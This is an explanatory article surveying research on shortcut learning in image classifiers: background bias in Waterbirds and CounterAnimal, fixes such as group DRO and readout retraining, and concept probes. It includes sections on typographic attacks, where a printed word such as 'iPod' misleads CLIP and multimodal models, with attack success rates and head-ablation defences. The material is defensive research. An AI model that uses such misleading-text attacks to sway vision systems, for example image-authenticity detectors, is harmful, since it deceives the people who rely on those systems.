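| Total | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,800 (90%) |

Ordinary training rewards accuracy over the whole set, so it favours the background over the animal's shape. Combining the two cues still misclassifies a cow on sand. A cow-like shape multiplies the odds of "cow" by 9 (90% to 10%), while sand divides them by 19 (95% to 5%). If the cues err independently, the odds of "cow" against "horse" are 9 to 19, so "horse" is the better guess. That guess is sensible for this collection, but it is a category error if the cow is in plain view.

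The classifier would again score 95% on new photographs with the same proportions, and a reader could not tell from that score that it gets every cow on sand wrong.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test for this problem called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. In the 4,795 training images, about 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

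Bird type and background divide the images into four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average, but only 60.0% on its worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so a classifier could get every waterbird on land wrong and lose little more than one percentage point.

The same network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, but it had apparently memorised many of those exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new birds. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network could fit the exceptions, average accuracy was still 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A classifier that relied only on the background, as in the cow example, would get similar results.

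They then introduced group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), a training method that reduces the error of whichever group is doing worst at the time instead of the average error. With early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 86.0%. Its drawback is that someone has to record the background of every training image.

A good worst-group score can also depend on which birds the rare group contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in that group and found that most existing methods then did notably worse. The score of PDE, one of the best methods, dropped by about 35%.

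### Retraining only the readout

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may never have learned what distinguishes a waterbird, or it may have learned this and given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a simple way to distinguish these cases. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds as usual, froze the encoder, and replaced the readout with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers of images from all four groups.

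Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% reported for group DRO, which retrains the whole network. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected, because the model no longer relied on a cue that is right 95% of the time.

A new readout cannot add a feature that the encoder lacks, so the information about the birds must have been there all along.

A second experiment left the readouts alone and replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

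| Share of training birds on their usual background | Land and water backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds in the wrong place could classify birds well when the background was removed. Its readout gave weight to the bird, but the background outweighed it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that each category's score was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Real readouts on this task therefore behave much like the toy readout that computed 4g + c − 2.

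Waterbirds is a favourable case, however, because the networks had first been trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. Their encoders probably had useful bird features before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half, such as a car or a truck. When the digit matched the category in 95% or 99% of training images, a new readout could still recover the harder feature. When the digit always matched, a network could classify every training image correctly from the digit alone, so training did little to make it learn the harder feature. Recovery still worked if the bottom half showed other digits or clothing, but it worked much less well for cars and trucks.

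### When the encoder is at fault

Texture bias is harder to fix by training only a new readout. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for an ordinary ResNet-50, using stylised images from Geirhos and colleagues. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81% when the whole network is trained on such images. Probes can recover shape from the late layers, but a new readout apparently corrects the bias only partly.

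Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, tried to determine whether individual mistakes came from the encoder or the readout. They studied a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten categories, including trucks, ships and frogs, and used CLIP as the reference. They fitted a linear map that converts ResNet-18's representation of an image into CLIP's format, then passed the converted representation of each misclassified image to CLIP's readout. If CLIP's readout gave the right answer, the encoder had evidently kept the necessary information, so they attributed the mistake to ResNet-18's readout. Otherwise, they attributed it to the encoder.

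ResNet-18 misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of those correctly. Hu and colleagues attributed 61 of these 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the readout. For one photograph of a ship, the converted representation was classified as "frog", which indicates an encoder error. For another, it was classified as "ship" although ResNet-18 had labeled the photograph "dog", which indicates a readout error.

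The study checked the method by deliberately damaging the network. After weights throughout the encoder were scrambled, the method attributed 4,271 mistakes to the encoder and 405 to the readout. After damage to the readout, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the readout. But when only one late block of the encoder was damaged, it wrongly attributed 3,064 mistakes to the readout and only 1,183 to the encoder. Some of the original 84 may therefore be late encoder errors. The study covers one network and mistakes of every kind, so it doesn't show how background errors in particular divide between the encoder and the readout.

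Skin-cancer detection is a practical case where both parts seem to be involved. In a public archive of skin images, nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. A classifier that learns "patch means benign" would be right on every archive image with a patch, but could miss a cancer in a patient wearing one. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained a ResNet-50 on these images and then gave it a new readout. They pasted patches onto some of the malignant images because the archive had no malignant cases with patches.

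| Images | Accuracy, original readout | Accuracy, new readout |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted on | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The gain on malignant images may have little to do with the patches. If the original classifier associated patches with benign skin, pasting one onto a malignant image should have lowered its accuracy, but it didn't. Benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training, which could by itself have biased the classifier towards "benign". The new readout was trained on equal numbers of each, which could explain both the gain on malignant images and the loss on benign ones.

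The new readout also did better with a patch than without one in both categories. The repair may have created a new shortcut by letting the readout learn to distinguish pasted patches, which appeared only on malignant images, from real ones, which appeared only on benign images.

Le and colleagues looked at what individual numbers in the last representation respond to. Some responded to the patch and others to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch, and to the patch when there was one. The new readout set 96% of its weights to zero but still used some numbers of this third kind. A readout can change how much weight such a number gets, but it can't separate the lesion from the patch within it, so this part of the error comes from the encoder. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their maps of what each number responds to may be inaccurate.

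### Replacing one shortcut with another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a test with two misleading cues instead of the one in Waterbirds. The classifier has to separate city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each vehicle appears against an urban or rural scene, beside a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the scene and the second object each match the vehicle 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of images.

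The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 loses when one or both cues are misleading, compared with its accuracy on images mixed in the same proportions as the training data. "Labelled" means the training method had a record of that cue for each image it used.

| Training method | Scene misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
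| Group DRO, scene labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| New readout, scene labelled | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| New readout, both labelled | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

When group DRO had labels for the scene, the network relied less on the scene, but its reliance on the second object more than doubled. This follows from the arithmetic in the cow example. The method penalises a rule that fails when the scene changes, but the second object still matches the vehicle 95% of the time, so it becomes the easiest remaining cue. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up.

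The last row also limits what one can conclude from Waterbirds. Even with both cues labelled, a new readout lost 45 points when both were misleading, while group DRO, which also retrained the encoder, lost 16. Either the encoder had learned too little about the vehicles, or the balanced set was too small to teach a readout to use what the encoder had learned.

Li and colleagues' own method trains several readouts, each on images with a different cue altered, and an extra component estimates how much weight each readout should get for a new image. The method lost only 5.9 points when both cues were misleading. It works only for cues the designers thought of beforehand, and a real photograph may contain many others.

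Their evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Training a new readout on images with altered backgrounds slightly reduced reliance on the background, but it also seemed to increase reliance on a watermark found in many training photographs of cartons. Adding the watermark to the validation images raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points with the new readout, compared with 30 points with the original. With 50 validation images per category, that difference is three photographs.

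### Larger models and CounterAnimal

Li and colleagues also measured background reliance in larger models. They compared accuracy on objects from nine broad categories when the background came from the object's own category and when it came from a random one. With random-category backgrounds, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 5.2 points of accuracy and a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet lost 6.5. A CLIP model of about the same size as the transformer lost 3.7.

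Size and extra data didn't always help, though. SWAG's developers first trained it, another large transformer, on 3.6 billion images. The version they then retrained in full on ImageNet lost 2.9 points, while the version in which they trained only a new readout lost 7.3. Training a readout on ordinary photographs, where backgrounds usually match the subject, can bring back the reliance on background.

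Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, suspected that tests derived from ImageNet make image-text models look better than they are, so they built a new test, CounterAnimal. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist, grouped by whether the surroundings are typical or unusual for the animal. In Wang and colleagues' best-known example, a CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

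They found such drops in CLIP models with different designs and training data, while models trained on ImageNet were affected less. They also argue that matching images with captions gives no extra protection against misleading backgrounds. This is plausible, since if most photographs captioned "polar bear" show snow, snow helps a model find the right caption. Larger models and better training data did reduce the problem.

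The comparison with ImageNet models is unfair to CLIP. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues chose the unusual backgrounds by looking for low CLIP accuracy. CounterAnimal therefore has the same flaw as ImageNet-M, which was built from ViT-3B's failures. The 2024 paper also reports that many animals in the unusual group are camouflaged, that some photographs are duplicates, and that some show no visible animal. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise concludes that the background alone cannot explain the drops in accuracy. Camouflage is very unlikely to explain the drop for a white bear on grass, but it may well do so for other species.

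Pasting the same animals onto different backgrounds avoids most of these problems. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, without training it on that set. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. It recognised 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. This is good evidence that CLIP used the background, and that it learned to do so from its training data.

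All of these measurements concern models from 2024 or earlier. Scores on cropped ImageNet objects give only a hint about newer systems, because cropping changes more than the background. Work on the problem continued in 2026 with *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, which proposes a way to make image-text representations ignore the background and turns CounterAnimal into a harder test. For example, all training photographs of one bird might show snow and all those of a similar bird might show grass, while most of the test photographs swap the backgrounds. Testing current multimodal models on animals pasted onto different backgrounds, as in Waterbirds, would show more directly whether they still depend on the background.

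### Present in a layer, but not necessarily used

Auditors often train a probe to check whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. But a probe may pick up information that the classifier never uses, and it may also detect the shortcut only indirectly. If most melanomas in the auditor's images have a ruler beside them, a probe can predict that a ruler is present from the network's information about the melanoma, even if the network has discarded information about the ruler.

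Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tried to prevent such indirect successes by considering all candidate concepts together. For each layer, their method finds the combination of concepts and the combination of the layer's numbers that vary most closely together. It subtracts that pattern and repeats the search until little is left. It then divides the explained variation among the concepts. Where two concepts account for the same variation, it assigns that variation to the stronger one.

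Suppose that, tested separately, the diagnosis accounts for 40% of the variation in a layer and a ruler for 10%, but 9 of those 10 points overlap with the diagnosis. ICON assigns the overlap to the diagnosis, so the diagnosis gets 40%, the ruler gets 1%, and the remaining 59% is reported as unexplained. Assigning overlaps to the concept with the stronger link reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a real shortcut if the network uses the concept with the weaker link.

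To test ICON on skin-cancer classifiers with a known shortcut, Rane and colleagues added an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a CNN on each version. The lens's share of the importance that ICON assigned at the final scores rose from about zero to 43%. ICON found the lens in the early layers of every network they compared layer by layer, including the one trained without it. The lens faded out four layers before the end of that network, but persisted to the output of a network trained with the lens on 40% of melanoma images.

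They then audited the clean network with images in which the lens nearly always appeared with melanoma. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while a linear probe gave it up to 12%.

ICON still only observes the network. A concept that explains variation in the final scores may be a proxy for something the auditor never listed, and the method misses information that a layer encodes non-linearly. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following it with a direct test. In simulated images with known causes, ICON was clearly more accurate than seven alternatives in the layers before the final score, but a standard statistical measure did slightly better at the final score.

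Rane and colleagues did this for a network that used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from other people. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. According to ICON, the network's final scores depended mainly on the person's sex, while a probe also pointed to body mass index and a history of addiction. When they retrained the network on people chosen so that sex no longer predicted drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%.

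## Written words that override the object

Researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper note reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, called such tricks typographic attacks. The article also shows a meerkat with "iPod" printed over it eight times, which CLIP scored as 95.5% iPod and 0.2% meerkat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, the word "pizza" also made CLIP classify a dog as a pizza.

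A person also reads the note but doesn't mistake the apple for an iPod, so this is a category error with a written word as the surface cue. Unlike the mistake with the cow on the beach, this one requires CLIP to be able to read. OpenAI hadn't set out to teach it to, but Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read, presumably because captions often repeat words visible in the picture.

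### One unit for a thing, its picture and its name

Goh and colleagues studied single neurons (individual numbers in a representation) in a CNN version of CLIP by looking at the images that gave each neuron its highest values. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to pictures of a spider or Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". OpenAI compares it to the "Halle Berry" neuron that neuroscientists had found in the human brain, which responds to photographs and sketches of the actress and to her written name.

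A neuron that responds to a photograph of a spider, a man in a red costume and the printed word "spider" looks like good evidence for a concept. The three images share almost no edges or textures, so the neuron can't depend on any one of those cues. In Buckner's terms it is highly abstract, because it tolerates much nuisance variation. OpenAI saw this abstraction as a simple explanation for CLIP's versatility, including its better performance than earlier systems on sketches, cartoons and statues.

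The same abstraction could explain why CLIP classified the apple labeled "iPod" as an iPod. A neuron that responds to the word "iPod" as if it were another view of the device no longer distinguishes the two. Another of CLIP's neurons responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". When the researchers added dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

But if the comparison with the brain is right, people also have neurons that respond to both a thing and its name, yet they don't confuse a name tag with its wearer. Shared neurons therefore can't be the whole cause. People must also keep track of whether they are looking at the thing or its name, and CLIP either loses that information or gives it too little weight. The poodle example doesn't show which, because the dollar signs added to the image could also have affected the answer through other neurons.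 Users of CLIP soon reported that better-worded captions made the mistake much rarer, which suggests that CLIP retains some of the information through its final stage.

### The attention heads that read

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the source of the mistake in five CLIP-type vision transformers, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. They printed the name of a wrong category on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. They then trained two linear probes on the CLS token at every layer, one to name the object and one to name the printed word. The object probe improved gradually across layers. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network, and ended above 99% accuracy in every model.

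The improvements came from attention. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and each have their own weights for how much the CLS token takes from every patch. To find the heads that pass on written words, Hufe and colleagues added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had little text of their own. A head's typographic attention score is the sum, over all these photographs, of

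(attention from the CLS token to patches with text) / (attention from the CLS token to all patches)

The CLS token also attends to itself, but the score excludes that attention. Suppose that for one photograph, a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the CLS token, 0.4 to patches with text and 0.1 to the other patches. The photograph then adds 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 to the head's score. In ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for text. The few that scored at least two standard deviations above the average were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe began to improve rapidly only after those heads.

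A high score shows that a head attends to text, but not that the head causes the mistake. Hufe and colleagues tested this by ablation, setting a head's contribution to the CLS token to zero and leaving the patches alone. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they switched off one at a time and kept it off if accuracy on the altered images rose. They stopped once accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by a percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no gain. They ended up switching off 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 26 of the 576 in ViT-bigG.

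They also gradually shifted the selected heads' attention between the CLS token and the patches. The model labeled the printed word instead of the object less often as attention moved toward the CLS token, and more often as it moved toward the patches. For a firearm with the word "banana" on it, suppressing the heads raised the score for "firearm" from 3.2% to 75.4%.

This is much better evidence than a probe can give. Hufe and colleagues kept only the ablations that helped on the altered training images, so some of the gain on those images results from the selection itself. But the same ablations also helped on photographs of handwritten notes that were not used to select them.

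### How many mistakes remain

The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet-100. In the last column, the network is intact, but a separate program has found and blurred the text in each image.

| Model | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after ablation | Misleading word, before | Misleading word, after ablation | Misleading word, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 75.0 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
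| ViT-L | 79.8 | 79.5 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 83.4 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-g | 83.2 | 82.6 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

ViT-g had the largest gain, 22.06 percentage points. No model lost as much as one point on ordinary images, and ViT-B improved slightly.

After ablation, the models still misclassified between 21% and 33% of the images with a misleading word, though they would have got many of these wrong even without the writing. The printed words had lowered ViT-g's accuracy by 36.5 points, and ablation restored 60% of that loss, compared with about 72% in the other four models. On RTA-100, a separate set of 1,000 pictures with misleading words, the models were wrong 27% to 38% of the time after ablation.

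Blurring the text worked better than switching off the heads at every model size. Hufe and colleagues point out that blurring requires running an extra program on every image and explains nothing about CLIP. It is still a useful comparison, because ViT-g scored 11 points higher with the words blurred than with the heads switched off, so the words evidently still affect the answer through some other route.

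The mistake also affects medical classifiers built on CLIP. On one set of skin images, misleading words lowered a melanoma classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Ablation raised it to 81.4%.

### Finding the heads without a search

Dyslexify works without retraining CLIP, but it needs labelled images and has to test the heads one at a time. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that avoids this search. It considers only the last fifth of the layers. Each head outputs a short list of numbers, and the method takes many random weighted sums of them, because some of these sums may happen to track written words.

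For each weighted sum, the program calculates how the total would change if the CLS token attended slightly more to a given patch. This change is A × (V − F), where A is the attention the patch already gets, V is the weighted sum for that patch alone, and F is the average of V over all patches, weighted by attention. More attention to a patch therefore raises the total only if V is greater than F. The program ignores negative results and compares the mean for patches with text to the mean for the rest. If these are 0.09 and 0.01, the score is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. It then averages the scores for each head and selects heads that stand out from others in their layer. This takes less than a minute per model and uses 1,280 images on which the program itself has printed the text.

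Averaged over five models, the method reached 71.7% on RTA-100. Dyslexify reached 67.0% when Liu and colleagues gave it an equally small sample of images, and 68.5% with its full data. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images fell from 81.5% to 81.0%. The July method is therefore faster and somewhat more effective, but the models still labeled 7% to 31% of images by the written word, depending on the model and the test set, compared with 31% to 53% before.

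Both methods suppress the selected heads on every image, even those without text. In November, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free images. In one version, this cut the average loss on ordinary images from 1.0 points to 0.2, while accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 69.9% to 67.7%.

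### Retraining a model to read or ignore

In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) wanted multimodal language models to ignore a misleading word when asked about an object, but to read when asked about text. They took photographs from a dataset that already had questions about the text in them, wrote new questions about the objects, and made copies of the photographs with a misleading word added. They trained one group of models only on object questions with misleading words, which taught them to ignore text, and another group on an equal mixture of both kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about objects and open questions about text.

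| Model | Object, no added word | Object, misleading word | Reading, no added word | Reading, misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 92.5 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Trained to ignore text | 96.8 | 97.6 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| Trained on both | 97.2 | 97.0 | 53.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 96.1 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Trained to ignore text | 97.9 | 98.7 | 68.5 | 60.9 |
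| Trained on both | 98.1 | 98.7 | 84.1 | 85.1 |

Training on the mixture removed nearly all the object mistakes, with little loss of reading ability. In a further test on two models, training only the language part worked about as well as training the whole system, but training only the image encoder did not, so the encoders were apparently already supplying the information needed.

The object scores are probably inflated, though. In the multiple-choice questions, the added word is always one of the wrong options, so a model can learn to reject whichever option is written on the picture. After training on the mixture, Qwen3-VL scored 98.1% with no added word and 99.4% with the words closest in meaning to the right answer, which had misled it most before. If it had only learned to ignore the word, the word shouldn't have helped. Four of the six retrained models show this pattern. The shortcut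 can't explain the whole gain, since the models also improved on open questions about objects, which have no options to reject.

For current multimodal models, retraining seems far more effective than removing heads from the encoder. When Liu and colleagues applied their July method to the encoders of seven such models, accuracy on similar questions rose by less than two points in each. Hufe and colleagues had expected difficulty here because their repair protects only the CLS token, while many multimodal models also use the patches, which still carry the text.

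### What the repairs cost on a labelled bottle

If two brown bottles look the same but one is labelled "vinegar" and the other "soy sauce", reading the labels is the right way to classify them. The same method is right for a few hundred of ImageNet's validation photographs.

Hufe and colleagues tested how well the repaired models could still read, using IIIT5K, a collection of pictures of words. Each model had to pick the right word from a list. With the shorter of two lists, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-H's from 63.5% to 51.3%. The researchers call the repaired models "dyslexic" and advise against using them where reading is useful. ViT-H lost much less reading accuracy than ViT-B but gained slightly more on images with misleading words, so the gain wasn't proportional to the loss.

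Liu and colleagues' July paper reports no such reading test for the repaired CLIP models, but a similar loss seems likely because the method removes the same kind of head. The condition they added in November depends on how strongly a head responds. It protects images without text, but probably wouldn't protect the bottle, because a label naming the contents could trigger it just as a note on an apple does. Blurring would remove the label altogether.

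Waseda and colleagues' models can still read a label when asked what it says. But in training, when the question was about an object, the word added to the picture was always false. If a model learned from this to reject written options, it might give the wrong answer when asked what is in a bottle correctly labeled "vinegar". Their benchmark can't rule this out because it doesn't include objects with true labels added.

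### Whether later models still make the mistake

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They also made a copy of each photograph with the word covered. Each system had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| System | Word covered | Word visible |
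|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L at 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-bigG | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The 99 image-text models in the study lost 26 points on average, and larger ones did no better than smaller ones. Training data mattered more than size. Versions of ViT-B/16 trained on different collections scored from 68% to 92% with the word visible. Models with smaller patches were generally easier to mislead, perhaps because they can make out the letters better. If so, some of the more resistant models may just be worse at recognizing the word.

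That explanation is less plausible for the multimodal language models. Westerhoff and colleagues found that systems with larger language models made the mistake less often and also did better on reading tests. The two LLaVA models use the same image encoder as CLIP in the first row of the table. CLIP followed the note on two thirds of the photographs, but the larger LLaVA named the object on 85% of them. The encoder must therefore preserve a good deal of information about the object even when CLIP answers with the word.

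GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and there appear to be no published SCAM results for the leading models of late 2026. *Read or Ignore?* shows that Qwen3-VL, also from 2025, still lost 24 points to misleading words. In September 2026, *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* reported that printed words could still sway models including GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 when they judged whether a picture was real or fake. This mistake is slightly different, because a caption can be legitimate evidence of where a picture came from, but a note is no evidence that an apple is an iPod.

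### A better concept of an apple, or less reading?

Dyslexify mainly removes some of CLIP's ability to read. The ablation adds no information about apples, and accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. The repaired model resists the note roughly as a person who can't read English would. Its concept of an iPod has improved in one limited sense, since it now applies the name to fewer things that aren't iPods. But it does so by using less of the information in the picture, and it does worse on the bottles as a result.

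Someone who can read knows that the note says "iPod" and that the object behind it is an apple. Waseda and colleagues' models come closer to this because they can identify both the word and the object in the same picture. In a stricter test, a model would have to name only the object in a mix of pictures, some showing apples with false notes and others showing plain bottles with true labels. A CLIP model without its reading heads should do well on the apples and badly on the bottles. If a retrained model also failed on the bottles, it would have learned to ignore writing when identifying objects, rather than to recognize when a word describes the object it is attached to.

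## Lizards grouped with plants, and the missing hierarchy of categories

ViT-B, a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, represents lizards much like some plants and fruits. A person who knows what a lizard is knows that it is an animal, and in that respect more like a dog than a fern. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues attribute the model's grouping to similar textures, colours or backgrounds. They treat it as one case of a general fault in which networks learn which photographs belong to the same category, but much less about how the categories are related.

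ViT-B could label every lizard correctly even if its representation of a lizard is closer to a cabbage's than to a dog's. This problem appears when someone reuses the encoder for a broader category, such as "animal", and gives it a lizard as the example.

### Choosing the odd one out

Psychologists study how people relate categories by showing them three pictures and asking which is least like the other two. Researchers can give a network the same test without requiring a verbal answer. For each pair of images, they multiply the network's two representations number by number and add up the products. The pair with the highest total counts as the most similar, and the remaining image is the network's odd one out.

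Suppose each representation has only two numbers, the first for leafy green texture and the second for animal features. A lizard on a leaf is (2, 1), a fern is (1, 0) and a dog is (0, 1).

| Pair | Similarity | After halving the first number and doubling the second |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 | 1×0.5 + 2×0 = 0.5 |
| Lizard and dog | 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 | 1×0 + 2×2 = 4 |
| Fern and dog | 1×0 + 0×1 = 0 | 0.5×0 + 0×2 = 0 |

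The model first pairs the lizard with the fern, leaving the dog as the odd one out. Softmax over the three pairwise similarities gives this pair a probability of 67%, and the other two 24% and 9%, so the choice is uncertain. After the change, the model pairs the lizard with the dog at a probability of 95%. The representations contain no new information, but the animal features now have more weight.

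### A teacher fitted to human choices

Muttenthaler and colleagues made this kind of adjustment to a large version of SigLIP. They used THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made among pictures of 1,854 objects. They left SigLIP's encoder unchanged and fitted a linear map, which replaces each number in the representation with a weighted sum of all of them plus a constant. A penalty kept the map close to a plain rescaling, so images that were near neighbours mostly remained near neighbours. They fitted the map to estimated probabilities for the three options, so it also captured where people disagree.

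Agreement with people's choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and a model could be expected to reach at most about 66.7%, because people disagree with one another.

The adjusted SigLIP then served as a teacher for other networks. Fine-tuning a network directly on THINGS nearly always made it worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example each, probably because 1,854 pictures are too few. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used the teacher to group ImageNet's training images into clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. They called this dataset AligNet and fine-tuned seven networks on it to give the same probabilities while keeping their weights close to the original values.

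### Three levels of similarity

To test the networks, the team collected Levels, a new set of choices made by 473 people looking at triplets of ImageNet photographs. A coarse triplet shows images from three different categories, a fine triplet shows three from the same category, and a class-boundary triplet shows two from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a network's answer counts as correct if it matches the majority's. The human score is how often one person agrees with the majority of the others.

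The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning on AligNet. CapPa learned by writing captions, and the two DINO models learned from unlabeled images.

| System | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, ImageNet labels | 40.1 → 67.1 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 92.2 → 93.8 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet labels | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
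| CapPa | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| People | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

On coarse triplets, ViT-B and ViT-L scored barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, all seven networks scored above the human figure. This doesn't mean they judge similarity better than people do, because a majority vote evens out individual quirks, and a network trained on averaged judgments can predict that vote more often than a single person can. On fine triplets, the gains were smaller and no network reached the human figure.

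Muttenthaler and colleagues also gave the triplets to Google's multimodal models Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and asked which image was least similar to the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority on 61.3% of both coarse and fine triplets, and on 89.9% at class boundaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed on 55.0% of coarse triplets, 58.8% of fine ones and 89.2% at class boundaries. Neither model matched the AligNet networks on coarse or class-boundary triplets. The researchers report that this holds overall, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat five of the seven networks on fine triplets. It was within a point of the human figure on coarse ones. The newer Gemini did better at every level, so the coarse fault may have been diminishing in multimodal models by 2025 without any special training on similarity. Because both models answered in words, the scores don't show how their image encoders arrange the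 categories.

### Why labels teach boundaries but not relations

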